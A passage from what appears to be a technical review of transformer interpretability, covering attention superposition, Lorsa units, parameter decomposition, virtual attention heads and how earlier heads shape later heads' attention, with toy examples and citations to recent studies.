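| 2 | about a quarter |
| 3 | about an eighth |
| more than 3 | about an eighth |

By this count, about half of the units draw on several heads. He and colleagues also give a lower figure of about 25 per cent, which matches the share of units that need three or more heads. The count also depends on the 90 per cent threshold, because a unit that gets 85 per cent of its output from one head and 15 per cent from another counts as shared.

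One of the shared units does induction for the word "you", with heads 5.0 and 5.7 contributing about equally. The researchers measured every head's contribution to induction, and these two were among the five strongest, so someone studying either head alone would probably have found induction. Two heads doing one job is almost the reverse of superposition, in which a layer has more jobs than heads. To tell how many of the shared units are like this one, we would need to know what each contributing head does by itself.

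The count could also depend on how the units are initialized. Most of He and colleagues' units ended up inactive, which wasted much of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a later procedure that starts each group of units in the directions that one original head actively uses. A unit that starts inside one head may be more likely to stay there, so a model trained this way might show less sharing even for the same original layer.

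Lorsa can be useful even if we don't know how computation is divided among the original heads. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe an online tool that traces how a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reaches a prediction. The tool represents the attention layers with Lorsa units and the MLP layers with learned features. For each unit, it lists the pairs of features that make the unit attend from one token to another.

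### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders and Lorsa both learn to imitate a layer, and a good imitation may reach the same output by a different procedure. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing the model's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + remainder

where each piece reads along one direction v and writes along one direction u. Unlike the directions in singular value decomposition, these can overlap, so there can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Training also keeps the remainder small.

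Another network estimates each piece's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Removing all or part of a piece with an importance of 0 should not change the model's prediction. During training, the researchers test this by removing random combinations of unimportant pieces, and combinations chosen by an adversarial search to do as much damage as possible. A further penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.

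Only removing all the unimportant pieces together would miss pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a coordinate and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the coordinate by 5. Removing many different combinations of pieces exposes such pairs.

The decomposed model is small, with four layers and six heads per layer. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one token. The method found 15 pieces in use in the query weights of the second attention layer and 48 in its key weights, none of them confined to a single head.

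That finding alone is weak evidence of sharing. The model stores the query weights of all six heads in one matrix, so the vector u of each piece has six parts, one per head. Nothing in the method tells a piece to stay within one of them. A piece could have small weights in five heads that make no difference to what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore examined how pairs of pieces affect attention. In head h, a query piece and a key piece together add this much to the score for token i attending to token j:

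(v_Q · x_i) × (u_Qʰ · R u_Kʰ) × (v_K · x_j)

The matrix R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, which is how this model represents position. The first and last factors measure how strongly each piece responds to its token and are the same in all six heads. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so one pair of pieces can make several heads attend in related ways.

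The job of attending to the previous token seems to be shared across heads. Head L1H1 (layer 1, head 1, counting from zero) puts about 60 per cent of its attention there, so researchers would usually call it a previous-token head. Query piece 316 and key piece 329 have their largest weights in this head but also substantial weights in others. Both are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Together they raise attention scores at short distances in several heads.

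Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. This confirms that heads other than L1H1 attend to recent tokens through the same mechanism as L1H1.

However, the heads may not be moving the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read and write, and found little more overlap than expected between random matrices. This may be because the heads together copy more about the recent tokens than a single head could. But the differences from random matrices were small, and they consider this only weak evidence.

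The penalties used in training could also explain the shared pieces. Suppose five heads each tend separately to attend to recent tokens, and all of them read the same nearly constant part of the residual stream to do so. The decomposition could use one piece per head, but all five pieces would be important on nearly every token. A single piece covering all five heads would do the same thing for about a fifth of the penalty, so training would combine them. Removing the combined piece would then reduce attention in all five heads, as in the experiment, even if the heads used the information from those tokens for unrelated purposes. The result therefore shows that the heads attend to recent tokens because of a shared input, but it doesn't establish that they do a shared job.

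The same query piece also works with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words like "the" and "and". It's important on 16 per cent of tokens. Together, the two pieces increase attention to these text boundaries, mostly at longer distances. Nearly every head in the layer contributes, but over different ranges. L1H2 attends slightly to very recent boundaries, L1H0 and L1H5 to those a few tokens back, and L1H4 to those many tokens back. L1H1 mainly makes boundary tokens attend to themselves. The model could use this information to close a bracket or to track whether the current token is inside a quotation.

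In this layer, several heads share one job, and one head, L1H1, takes part in more than one job. Attention superposition would involve both. But since each head covers its own range of distances, we could also say that the layer has several boundary heads, each fairly simple to describe. The evidence comes from the weights and from attention on example prompts.

A third job is spread across fewer heads. Query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with one key piece that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there seems", although they sometimes make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Their effect is strongest in L1H3, weaker in L1H5 and close to zero in the other four heads. Since the method can find a fairly local job, the wide spread of the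 other two is less likely to be only a result of how the method stores the pieces.

It's harder to say how completely the pieces describe the model. When the model ran with only the pieces that had some importance at each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the predictions. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions were completely different.

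Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should withstand every such attack, because a long enough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference from parts of the model that normally do nothing. But they expect a better decomposition could withstand much more than theirs does. For now, the pieces are useful evidence about how this small model works, but not a complete list of its mechanisms.

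### What would count as a confirmed example

After their work on transcoders in 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn and Luger worked on both projects. The two statements are compatible because the transcoder experiment, which compared averages over a very large number of features, could suggest that sharing is common without identifying a particular job that anyone could check.

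Luger and colleagues would accept a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from a few heads together. They would also be interested in a job hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. Such a job would be the attention version of the invented feature spread thinly over a hundred neurons.

Many known cases of cooperation between heads don't meet this standard. Several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 together work out when to break a line of text, but Luger and colleagues exclude them because each is interpretable alone. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found another such group by asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and "discordance heads" do so if they conflict. The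 same heads also help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

When the researchers scaled up the output of just one of these heads, the model's answer reversed. Changing several heads together had a stronger effect. Turning "no" into "yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than turning "yes" into "no" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of the statement, and that the model answers "yes" only if all the checks succeed. Several heads contribute to one result, so the computation is distributed. It doesn't require superposition, because there need not be more jobs than heads and we can describe what each head contributes.

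Bushnaq and colleagues also make this distinction. They describe their attention behaviours as distributed, and prefer to keep the term "attention head superposition" for layers that carry out more computations than there are heads sharing them. They studied three behaviours in a layer with six heads, which is too few to show this. The previous-token behaviour doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard either, since anyone looking at L1H1 alone would see that it attends mostly to the previous token.

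Even if we had a full list of jobs, counting them wouldn't be enough to show superposition, because six heads could do twelve jobs, two each, without sharing any. In the toy model with five features and two heads, the convincing sign of superposition was unavoidable interference. To find interference in a language model, we would look for heads that move information their jobs don't require, and for other heads or later layers that remove it.

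Suppose that, at some token, head A adds 1 to a coordinate for "plural" and 0.5 to a coordinate for "year", while head B adds 1 to "plural" and subtracts 0.5 from "year". Together they add 2 to "plural" and nothing to "year". A researcher who looked only at head A would conclude that it also moves information about years. If we removed head B, the unwanted 0.5 that head A adds to "year" would remain in the output.

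Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because a convincing example would have to rule out a simpler description. The cancellation in the two-head solution to the skip-trigram task, for instance, turned out to be part of an ordinary procedure. Luger and colleagues suggest a useful first step that doesn't involve sharing, which is the earlier test of splitting a head like the line-length head into one head per job. If a method can't do this for one head, there is less reason to trust it on a group of heads.

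### Units with more than one dimension

All of these methods divide attention or weights into pieces that each write along a single direction. This works well for a skip-trigram, which always makes the same few words more likely, but less well for induction, because an induction head copies whatever word it finds and needs a different output direction for each type of word. Heads that continue a sequence, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2", have the same problem. Luger and colleagues point out that one-directional methods split such behaviours into many features, although each behaviour might be easier to understand as one. They suspect that a good method would split the line-length head in Claude Haiku 3.5 into three features but keep the answer-selection head as a single feature with many dimensions.

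Splitting also affects estimates of sharing, because the fraction of units that span several heads can differ from the fraction of jobs that do. Suppose a layer has two similar induction heads, and a method represents their work as 200 units, one for each word they copy. If each of these units draws on both heads, and the layer has 200 other units that each use one head, then half of the layer's units are shared even though there is only one shared job. He and colleagues found induction units for "you", "ve" and last names, which shows that Lorsa does divide induction in this way.

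If a broad job has been split up, its parts should be recognizable by their shared attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues looked for groups of transcoder features that mixed the heads in nearly the same proportions. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and similar rules, and a few large ones for induction and copying. Some groups had a clear theme, such as induction in code or tracking the position within a sentence. But however finely the researchers divided the features, the group sizes formed a smooth range, with many small groups and progressively fewer large ones. An analysis of features learned from two layers at once gave the same result.

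This suggests that attention jobs range from narrow to broad rather than falling into two types. Some induction features may copy many properties of a token, and others only a few. That would make it hard to choose in advance a single number of output dimensions for every unit.

A head may also need several dimensions to determine where it attends. In He and colleagues' experiments, Lorsa became much less accurate when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, even though the total number of parameters was the same. They note that an induction head has to recognize many different previous tokens, which may be impossible with one query direction and one key direction.

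Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from feature pairs, each made of one query direction and one key direction. In almost every version they tried, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features were available. These were often easy to interpret, with some matching surnames and others matching words for directions. But the rebuilt patterns were still not accurate enough. They couldn't rule out a fault in the training, but suspected that pairs of single directions were too simple, and turned to features with more dimensions.

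Parameter decomposition could in principle avoid the problem by grouping its pieces into larger components after training. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for this, but it groups pieces that are important at the same token. In an induction head, the query pieces act at the repeated word and the key pieces act at an earlier token, so they might never be important at the same token. The method would then leave them in separate groups, although neither does anything without the other.

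Luger and colleagues think most attentional features may need only about two to six dimensions, and researchers have interpreted features in that range before. But some may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head has. If so, even a method that found the right units would leave researchers with some that are as hard to describe as the answer-selection head.

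## Virtual attention heads: chains of heads across layers

A virtual attention head forms when a later head picks up what an earlier head wrote at one token and carries it to another. Researchers call this V-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its value weights. (It can also enter through the queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends.)

### From layers to paths

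A model with two attention layers and no MLP layers is a product of four factors: embed, first layer, second layer, unembed. Each layer keeps the residual stream and adds its heads' outputs to it. If h₁ stands for any head in the first layer and h₂ for any head in the second, the model is

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h₂ A^h₂ ⊗ W_OV^h₂) (Id + Σ_h₁ A^h₁ ⊗ W_OV^h₁) (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying this out gives three types of term:

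- the direct path, Id ⊗ W_U W_E
- one path for each head h in either layer, A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
- one path for each pair of heads, (A^h₂ A^h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E)

The first two types also occur in a one-layer model. The third is new, and we can derive it by following one piece of information. Head h₁ takes the vector x_k of token k, multiplies it by W_OV^h₁ and adds it to token j with weight A^h₁_jk. Head h₂ then reads token j, multiplies what it finds by W_OV^h₂ and adds it to token i with weight A^h₂_ij. Adding up all the intermediate tokens j, the amount that reaches token i from token k is

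(Σ_j A^h₂_ij A^h₁_jk) W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ x_k

The sum in brackets is an entry of the matrix product A^h₂ A^h₁. The whole expression has the same form as an ordinary head's output, with A^h₂ A^h₁ as the attention pattern and W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ as the OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues treat the pair as a head of its own, written h₂ ∘ h₁. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived the same sum of paths earlier that year, for a different purpose, in *Attention is not all you need*.

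### Two steps back

Suppose a model reads *dogs very often* and should continue with *bark* rather than *barks*. Its residual stream has three coordinates, which represent "this token is plural", "the previous token is plural" and "the token two back is plural". A start token comes before *dogs*. Every token has a vector of zeros except *dogs*, which has (1, 0, 0).

Each of the two layers has one head, and both heads attend entirely to the previous token. The first head reads the first coordinate and writes to the second. At *very*, it attends to *dogs*, and the stream there becomes (0, 1, 0). The second head reads the second coordinate and writes to the third. At *often*, it attends to *very* and reads the 1 that the first head wrote there, and the stream at *often* becomes (0, 0, 1). The information the model needs is now at *often*, although neither head attended from *often* to *dogs*.

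| Attending token | Either head attends to | The virtual head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | start | start |
| **very** | dogs | start |
| **often** | very | dogs |

The second head's OV matrix must also read some of what the first head's OV matrix writes. If the second head read the first coordinate instead of the second, the product of the two patterns would still link *often* to *dogs*, but the product of the OV matrices would be zero, so no information would pass between the two words.

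Real previous-token heads are less exact. If each gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous token and 0.2 to the current one, the virtual head gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the token two back. It gives 0.32 to the previous token, which it can reach in two ways, and 0.04 to the current one. A chain of ten such heads would give only about 0.11 to the token ten back and spread the rest over the tokens in between.

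Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already provide whatever is useful about attending two tokens back. Virtual heads could also combine more abstract patterns. For example, if one head attends to the start of a clause and another to the subject of a sentence, a chain of the two might find the subject of the previous clause. These are guesses about what would be useful to a model, and Elhage and colleagues didn't report finding such a chain.

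*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) points out that causal masking limits what a chain of heads can do, since each step must go backwards or stay in place. An induction head therefore can't continue "A B … A" by stepping back to the first A and then forward to B. Instead, its keys depend on the output of an earlier head.

### Counting the chains

A path through an attention-only model can, at each layer, either pass through one of the heads or skip the layer. With L layers of H heads, the number of paths that use exactly n heads is the number of ways to choose n layers, multiplied by Hⁿ. For the 12 layers of 12 heads in GPT-2 small, leaving out the MLP layers, the numbers are:

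| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 (the direct path) | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| any number | 13¹², or about 23 trillion |

More than a third of the 23 trillion paths pass through a head in every layer. A model the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads each, has 9,216 heads and about 42 million pairs of heads.

These chains aren't independent, because they share heads. If each were a separate mechanism, nobody could hope to understand a large model by studying its heads. Each head in GPT-2 small belongs to 132 of the 9,504 pairs, and all 132 use that head's weights. Training therefore can't adjust one pair without changing others, and a researcher who knows the 144 OV matrices can calculate the matrix of any chain.

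A head in GPT-2 small can pass on at most 64 dimensions of the 768-dimensional residual stream. A chain of heads is also limited to 64, because multiplying the heads' matrices can't increase their rank. The product of two heads' matrices is usually much weaker than either matrix, because the second head reads only the part of the first head's output that lies within its own 64 dimensions. The product is zero if the first head's output is orthogonal to all of those dimensions.

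This narrowness could be an advantage. Elhage and colleagues note that an ordinary head is larger than needed for a job like checking whether a text is in the first or third person, which requires moving very little information. A model could do many such small jobs with chains of existing heads instead of using a separate head for each.

Long chains also tend to lose the differences between tokens, as the blurred previous-token heads illustrate, because each head takes a weighted average of the previous head's averages. Dong and colleagues proved that in a transformer with no MLP layers or residual stream to carry information past the heads, the vectors of all tokens would quickly become identical as layers were added, under certain limits on the size of the weights. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar expansion into paths and assumes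 that longer paths spread their attention fairly evenly. That is a reasonable approximation for heads with diffuse patterns but not for sharp ones, such as two exact previous-token heads, which can be chained without this loss.

### What the expansion leaves out

The sum of paths is exact only if we hold the attention patterns fixed. The output of the first head, h₁, can change the queries and keys of the second head, h₂, and therefore its attention pattern A^h₂. Removing h₁ could thus change where h₂ attends as well as the information it moves. A virtual head's OV matrix depends only on the weights, but its attention pattern also depends on the text, so we have to run the model to compute it.

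Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector before each layer, adds a smaller complication. If other heads and layers have doubled the vector's length, everything in it counts half as much in the next layer. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a varying weight on each path, which makes it hard to compare chains that pass through different layers.

MLP layers are a more serious problem, because a neuron's response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each. Suppose a neuron subtracts 1.5 from its input and then applies a ReLU, and two paths each supply an input of 1. Either path alone gives 1 − 1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Together they give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. There's no correct way to divide the 0.5 between the paths.

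One can still choose a rule for dividing the credit among paths. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) holds each neuron's recorded activation fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention patterns, and divides the credit for it in proportion to what each earlier part supplied. In the invented case, each path would get half the credit, although neither could have activated the neuron alone. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) rewrites a network as a sum of polynomial terms and a computable remainder. That expansion isn't unique either, and the number of paths it produces grows faster than exponentially with depth.

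### Scoring pairs of heads

To find out which of the possible chains a model might use, researchers measure how well the second head's input directions match the first head's output directions. For V-composition, the composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

‖W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_OV^h₂‖ × ‖W_OV^h₁‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The score is 0 if the second head reads nothing that the first head writes, and it can't exceed 1. Replacing W_OV^h₂ with the second head's QK matrix, or its transpose, gives the scores for the other two types of composition.

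In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, these scores originally showed only one substantial type of connection, from a previous-token head to the keys of the induction heads. The researchers later found a bug in the code behind that figure. To save time, the code had reordered the matrices in a product, which is harmless for computing eigenvalues but can completely change a Frobenius norm, since AB can be zero when BA is not. The corrected figure showed more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens, but the previous-token head remained just as important.

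The score is hard to interpret in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed it for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to work together. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

A hypothetical pair of heads shows how this can happen. Suppose each head uses 64 equally strong directions in a 768-dimensional stream. If the directions are random, the score is about 0.036. If one of the first head's output directions coincides exactly with one of the second head's input directions and the other 63 stay random, the first head can pass one piece of information to the second without loss, but the score rises only to about 0.039. Even if all 64 directions coincided, the score would be only 0.125.

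Merullo and colleagues dealt with this by splitting a head into one-direction components with singular value decomposition and scoring each separately. In the invented pair, the shared component would score 0.125 and the others about 0.036. In GPT-2 small, they found that two components of head 3.0 matched the inputs of a later head, 7.9, far better than its other components did.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, tried another correction, measuring only how much the two sets of directions overlap, regardless of how strong each direction is. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked how well the highest-ranked pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles. A random ranking should score about 0.25. For connections through queries, the new measure scored 0.446 and the composition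 score 0.227. For connections through values, the new measure scored 0.289 and the composition score 0.215, so neither was much help in finding virtual heads made of known heads. Among the 20 strongest value connections on the new measure, only one joined two heads with known roles.

These results don't rule out that other virtual heads are important. Researchers had identified most of the known roles by studying a single task, and a chain between two heads with no known role would count against the measure even if it did something useful.

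In the most extensive survey so far, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Wang compared each score with the exact range expected if one head's directions were rotated at random. Between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs were far from chance. Some matched unusually well, while in others the later head read less of the earlier head's output than expected by chance.

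This is strong evidence that training shapes how heads fit together. It doesn't show that most pairs exchange much information, because random scores vary so little that even a small difference is statistically significant. For the invented pair above, a score only 2 per cent above or below the random average would be two standard deviations away. Wang also stresses that the map shows the channels the weights allow, not what passes through them on actual text.

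### Removing chains by length

A pair's score can't tell us whether the model would make worse predictions without it. We also can't switch a virtual head off directly, because it exists only as a term in the expanded equation. Even if each one matters little, thousands of them might matter together. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all the chains of a given length at once by running the model several times on the same text:

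1. Run the model normally and record all attention patterns. Every later run uses these patterns.
2. Let each head compute its output and save it, but add nothing to the stream. The predictions now come from the direct path alone.
3. Run the model again, adding the outputs saved in step 2 instead of the new ones. In step 2 every head had read only the embeddings, so the predictions now come from the direct path and from heads acting alone. Save the new outputs, which also contain chains of two.
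4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Each repetition allows chains with one more head.

The drop in the model's loss from one run to the next measures how much chains of that length contribute beyond the shorter ones. An attention-only model with 12 layers has 23 trillion paths, but this method takes 14 runs.

In the two-layer model, adding the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of what the model could do came from the direct path and individual heads, especially those in the second layer. The bug in the composition figure doesn't affect this result. The result is also better evidence than the scores because it measures predictions. But it covers only the average loss of one small model, and an average can hide a large effect on rare kinds of text.

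Dong and colleagues used a different test on three small transformers, each with six layers of two or three heads. One model was trained to memorize random labels, one to sort letters, and one to find which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. The researchers randomly sampled paths that pass through the same number of heads, added up their outputs and made predictions from the sum alone. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80, 60 and 65 per cent on the three tasks, respectively, while longer paths did little better than guessing.

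Both tests suggest that small models rely mostly on short paths. The second is weaker evidence against chains, because a few useful ones could be lost in a random sample. A six-layer model with two heads per layer has 12 paths through one head but 240 through four. This test also leaves out the shorter paths, and a long path may be useful only as a correction to them.

A more recent toy model gives the opposite result. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained models on sequences that give two names and then repeat one, such as "John Mary John". The correct answer is the name that occurs only once. One of the models had two layers with a single head each, and therefore one virtual head. It had no MLP layers or layer normalization, so the expansion is exact except that it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

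*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* tested each type of composition by subtracting the first head's output from what the second head read through its queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for queries, 93 per cent for values and 27 per cent for keys. By this test, values matter far more than keys, although the abstract describes the composition as working mainly through queries and keys.

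This shows that a trained model can depend heavily on a virtual head. But the drop in accuracy may exaggerate how much information the virtual head carries. Without V-composition, the model did worse than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing randomly among the six names, so its remaining parts must have been pushing it towards wrong answers. The task also doesn't require a virtual head, since a model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly.

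### Virtual heads in language models

The best-studied chain in a language model helps the name mover heads of GPT-2 small complete "Jerry and Mary … Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". At the second "Mary", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "Mary" and writes a signal that the name is repeated. At the final "to", an inhibition head attends to the second "Mary" and copies this signal. A name mover head then uses the signal to avoid copying "Mary".

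V-composition links the first two heads. Their combined pattern connects "to" with the first "Mary" through the second "Mary". The researchers who first mapped this circuit found the link by changing what one head passed to another. Merullo and colleagues then located it in the weights, as the two components that connect head 3.0 to head 7.9. Adding or removing the signal in these components at one of the first two names changed which name the model avoided. Changing other components or random heads didn't have this effect.

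In the control experiment described earlier, Balogh found that head 3.0 attends to earlier text in general, not only to repeated words. But Merullo and colleagues found that the two directions separated repeated from unrepeated tokens quite well in long random sequences. Both results can hold if the head's output is more specific than its attention pattern. The attention pattern alone would then be a poor guide to what the virtual head carries.

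Chen and colleagues recovered the same link without changing anything in the model. On 100 prompts, they traced what contributed to the values of each of four inhibition heads. Duplicate-token heads appeared in 95 per cent of these traces and induction heads, which can also detect the repeated name, in 96 per cent. Both were usually among the top two contributors. Previous-token heads appeared in only 21 per cent. But a head can contribute a lot without being necessary for the answer. The method also gives queries, keys and values equal weight by design, so it can't measure how important V-composition is compared with Q- and K-composition.

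Merullo and colleagues found a similar pair in Pythia-160M, where induction head 4.11 writes in directions that inhibition head 6.6 reads through its values. They left the rest of that circuit for later work.

Elhage and colleagues' ablation would miss this kind of virtual head because it removes chains from the stream but keeps the original attention patterns. In GPT-2 small, the repeated-name signal works by changing where the name mover head attends. If we removed the chain but kept the name mover's recorded pattern, that head would still attend to "Jerry", and the chain would appear to have no effect. This can't happen in a two-layer model, which has no third layer for a virtual head to influence. In deeper models, a small effect in this test would show only that virtual heads contribute little directly to the output.

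We also don't know how long useful chains get. If models solved multi-step problems by passing intermediate results along chains of heads, later steps should need later layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no such pattern in arithmetic problems. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers instead of adding steps. Long chains are therefore less likely to matter on such problems, but the study looked at whole layers and didn't test V-composition separately.

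Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that virtual heads might matter much more in large models than in the small one they studied. The evidence is still limited, consisting mainly of one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a similar link in Pythia-160M, and maps of which heads could be connected. None of these studies measured how much of a large model's performance depends on virtual heads.

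### What an attention pattern doesn't show

A head's attention pattern shows a single step. In *dogs very often*, the second head attends from *often* to *very*, but it collects information about *dogs*, which the first head had written there. Similarly, the inhibition head in GPT-2 small attends to the second "Mary", but the information it reads there depends on the first "Mary", which its pattern doesn't show.

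The earlier head's pattern is also incomplete, because it shows where the information came from but not where it goes next. In the invented example, the first head's output at *very* might not help predict the word after *very*. Someone who measured the head's effect only on that prediction would conclude that the head was useless, even though the model uses its output one token later.

Multiplying the two heads' attention patterns shows which positions a chain could have carried information from, but not whether it did. That also depends on whether the second head reads what the first one wrote.

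Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small attends almost entirely to the current token, so its attention pattern is close to the identity matrix. Multiplying by the identity changes nothing, so any virtual head it forms with an earlier head has nearly the same attention pattern as that earlier head, but a different OV matrix. Judging by its pattern, head 4.7 moves almost no information between tokens. But Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. They suggest that it may relay information from the earlier heads to the later ones. They couldn't yet say how much it adds, because the residual stream would carry the earlier heads' outputs forward anyway.

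## How earlier layers decide where a later head attends

In a virtual head, one head passes on information that another has moved. An earlier head can also change where a later head attends. Every head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, which from the second layer onwards contains the outputs of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues call the effect Q-composition when the earlier head changes the query by writing at the attending token, and K-composition when it changes a key by writing at a token the later head might attend to.

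A token may therefore attend to another because of something an earlier head wrote at either position, which a reader couldn't guess from the words alone.

### How two heads make an induction head

An induction head continues "A B … A" with B, so it has to attend from the second A to B. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the information that B followed A, which B's own embedding doesn't contain.

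Suppose a model reads the text *red fox saw red* and should continue with *fox*. At each word, the residual stream has one group of coordinates for the word itself and another for the word before it. The embedding fills in only the first group.

1. The previous-token head attends from each word to the one before and copies that word into the second group. The stream at *fox* now represents both "this word is *fox*" and "the previous word was *red*".
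2. In the next layer, the induction head computes its query from the first group. At the last word, the query represents *red*.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the second group. The key at *fox* also represents *red*, so it matches the query.
4. The head's OV circuit reads the first group at *fox* and raises the logit of *fox*.

If a match gives a score of 4 and everything else gives 0, the last *red* attends as follows:

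| Attended word | Its key represents | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | nothing | 0 | 0.02 |
| **fox** | red | 4 | 0.95 |
| **saw** | fox | 0 | 0.02 |
| **red** | saw | 0 | 0.02 |

Without the previous-token head, all four keys would be empty, and the induction head would attend equally to every word even though its own parameters were unchanged. Someone who saw only its original attention pattern might conclude that it associates *red* with *fox*.

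Elhage and colleagues checked this explanation in the weights of their two-layer model. If it is right, the path through the previous-token head should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should copy. The induction heads scored at the extreme positive end for both matching and copying on the eigenvalue measure the researchers had used to detect copying. They had first noticed these heads partly because of their strong K-composition, but a head with strong K-composition need not match identical tokens, so the result is still informative.

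Some induction heads may use both types of composition. To predict C after "A B C … A B", an induction head can use information from two earlier heads. One writes "the previous token was A" at the second B, and this enters the query. The other writes "the token two back was A" at C, and this enters the key. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is why some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token.

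An induction head can also be built from Q-composition alone if the model stores each token's position in the residual stream. In the example, a first head would find the earlier *red* and copy its position to the last *red*. The second head would then use that copied position to form a query for the position right after the earlier *red*.

K-composition is also easy to miss with gradients, which researchers often use to estimate what caused an output. If a token has attention weight a, that weight changes with the token's score at a rate of a(1 − a). The rate is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. As an induction head's attention weight on *fox* approaches 1, gradients attribute less of the output to the *red* before it, even though *red* is why the head attends to *fox*.

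### All the paths behind one score

In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, the stream that a second-layer head reads is a sum of 13 terms, the embedding and the outputs of 12 heads. The head multiplies the stream at the attending token i by the stream at the attended token j, so the score is a sum over all pairs of terms:

score_ij = Σ_a Σ_b p_a(i)ᵀ W_QK p_b(j)

In this formula, p_a(i) is one of the 13 terms at token i, and p_b(j) is one of the 13 at token j. That gives 13 × 13 = 169 products:

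| What the product compares | Number |
|---|---|
| two embeddings, as in a one-layer model | 1 |
| an earlier head's output with an embedding (Q-composition) | 12 |
| an embedding with an earlier head's output (K-composition) | 12 |
| the outputs of two earlier heads (both) | 144 |

The induction head in the example needs only one of these products, which compares the embedding of the last *red* with the previous-token head's output at *fox*. For a third-layer head, the stream contains 169 terms: the embedding, 24 paths through one head and 144 paths through two. Its score is a sum of 169 × 169 = 28,561 products. In an ordinary transformer, the MLP outputs add more products.

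Two heads linked by V-composition form a virtual head, which moves information from one token to another as a single head does. Q- and K-composition do not form virtual heads, because information arrives separately at tokens i and j and the later head compares the two. The result is a number that affects how strongly i attends to j. The later head's OV circuit still determines what information moves from j to i.

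The softmax also prevents us from splitting an attention pattern into one part per product. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, both with a score of 0, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If one product adds 2 to the first token's score, its weight rises to 0.88. If a second product adds another 2, the weight rises only to 0.98. Both products add the same amount to the score, but whichever we add first seems to raise the weight almost four times as much.

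### A head that attends to the odd one out

In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found an attention head whose pattern had a hidden cause. The tokens involved in its strongest attention were mostly place names, with some names of people and teams. The examples didn't fit the obvious guess that the head links things that belong together. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

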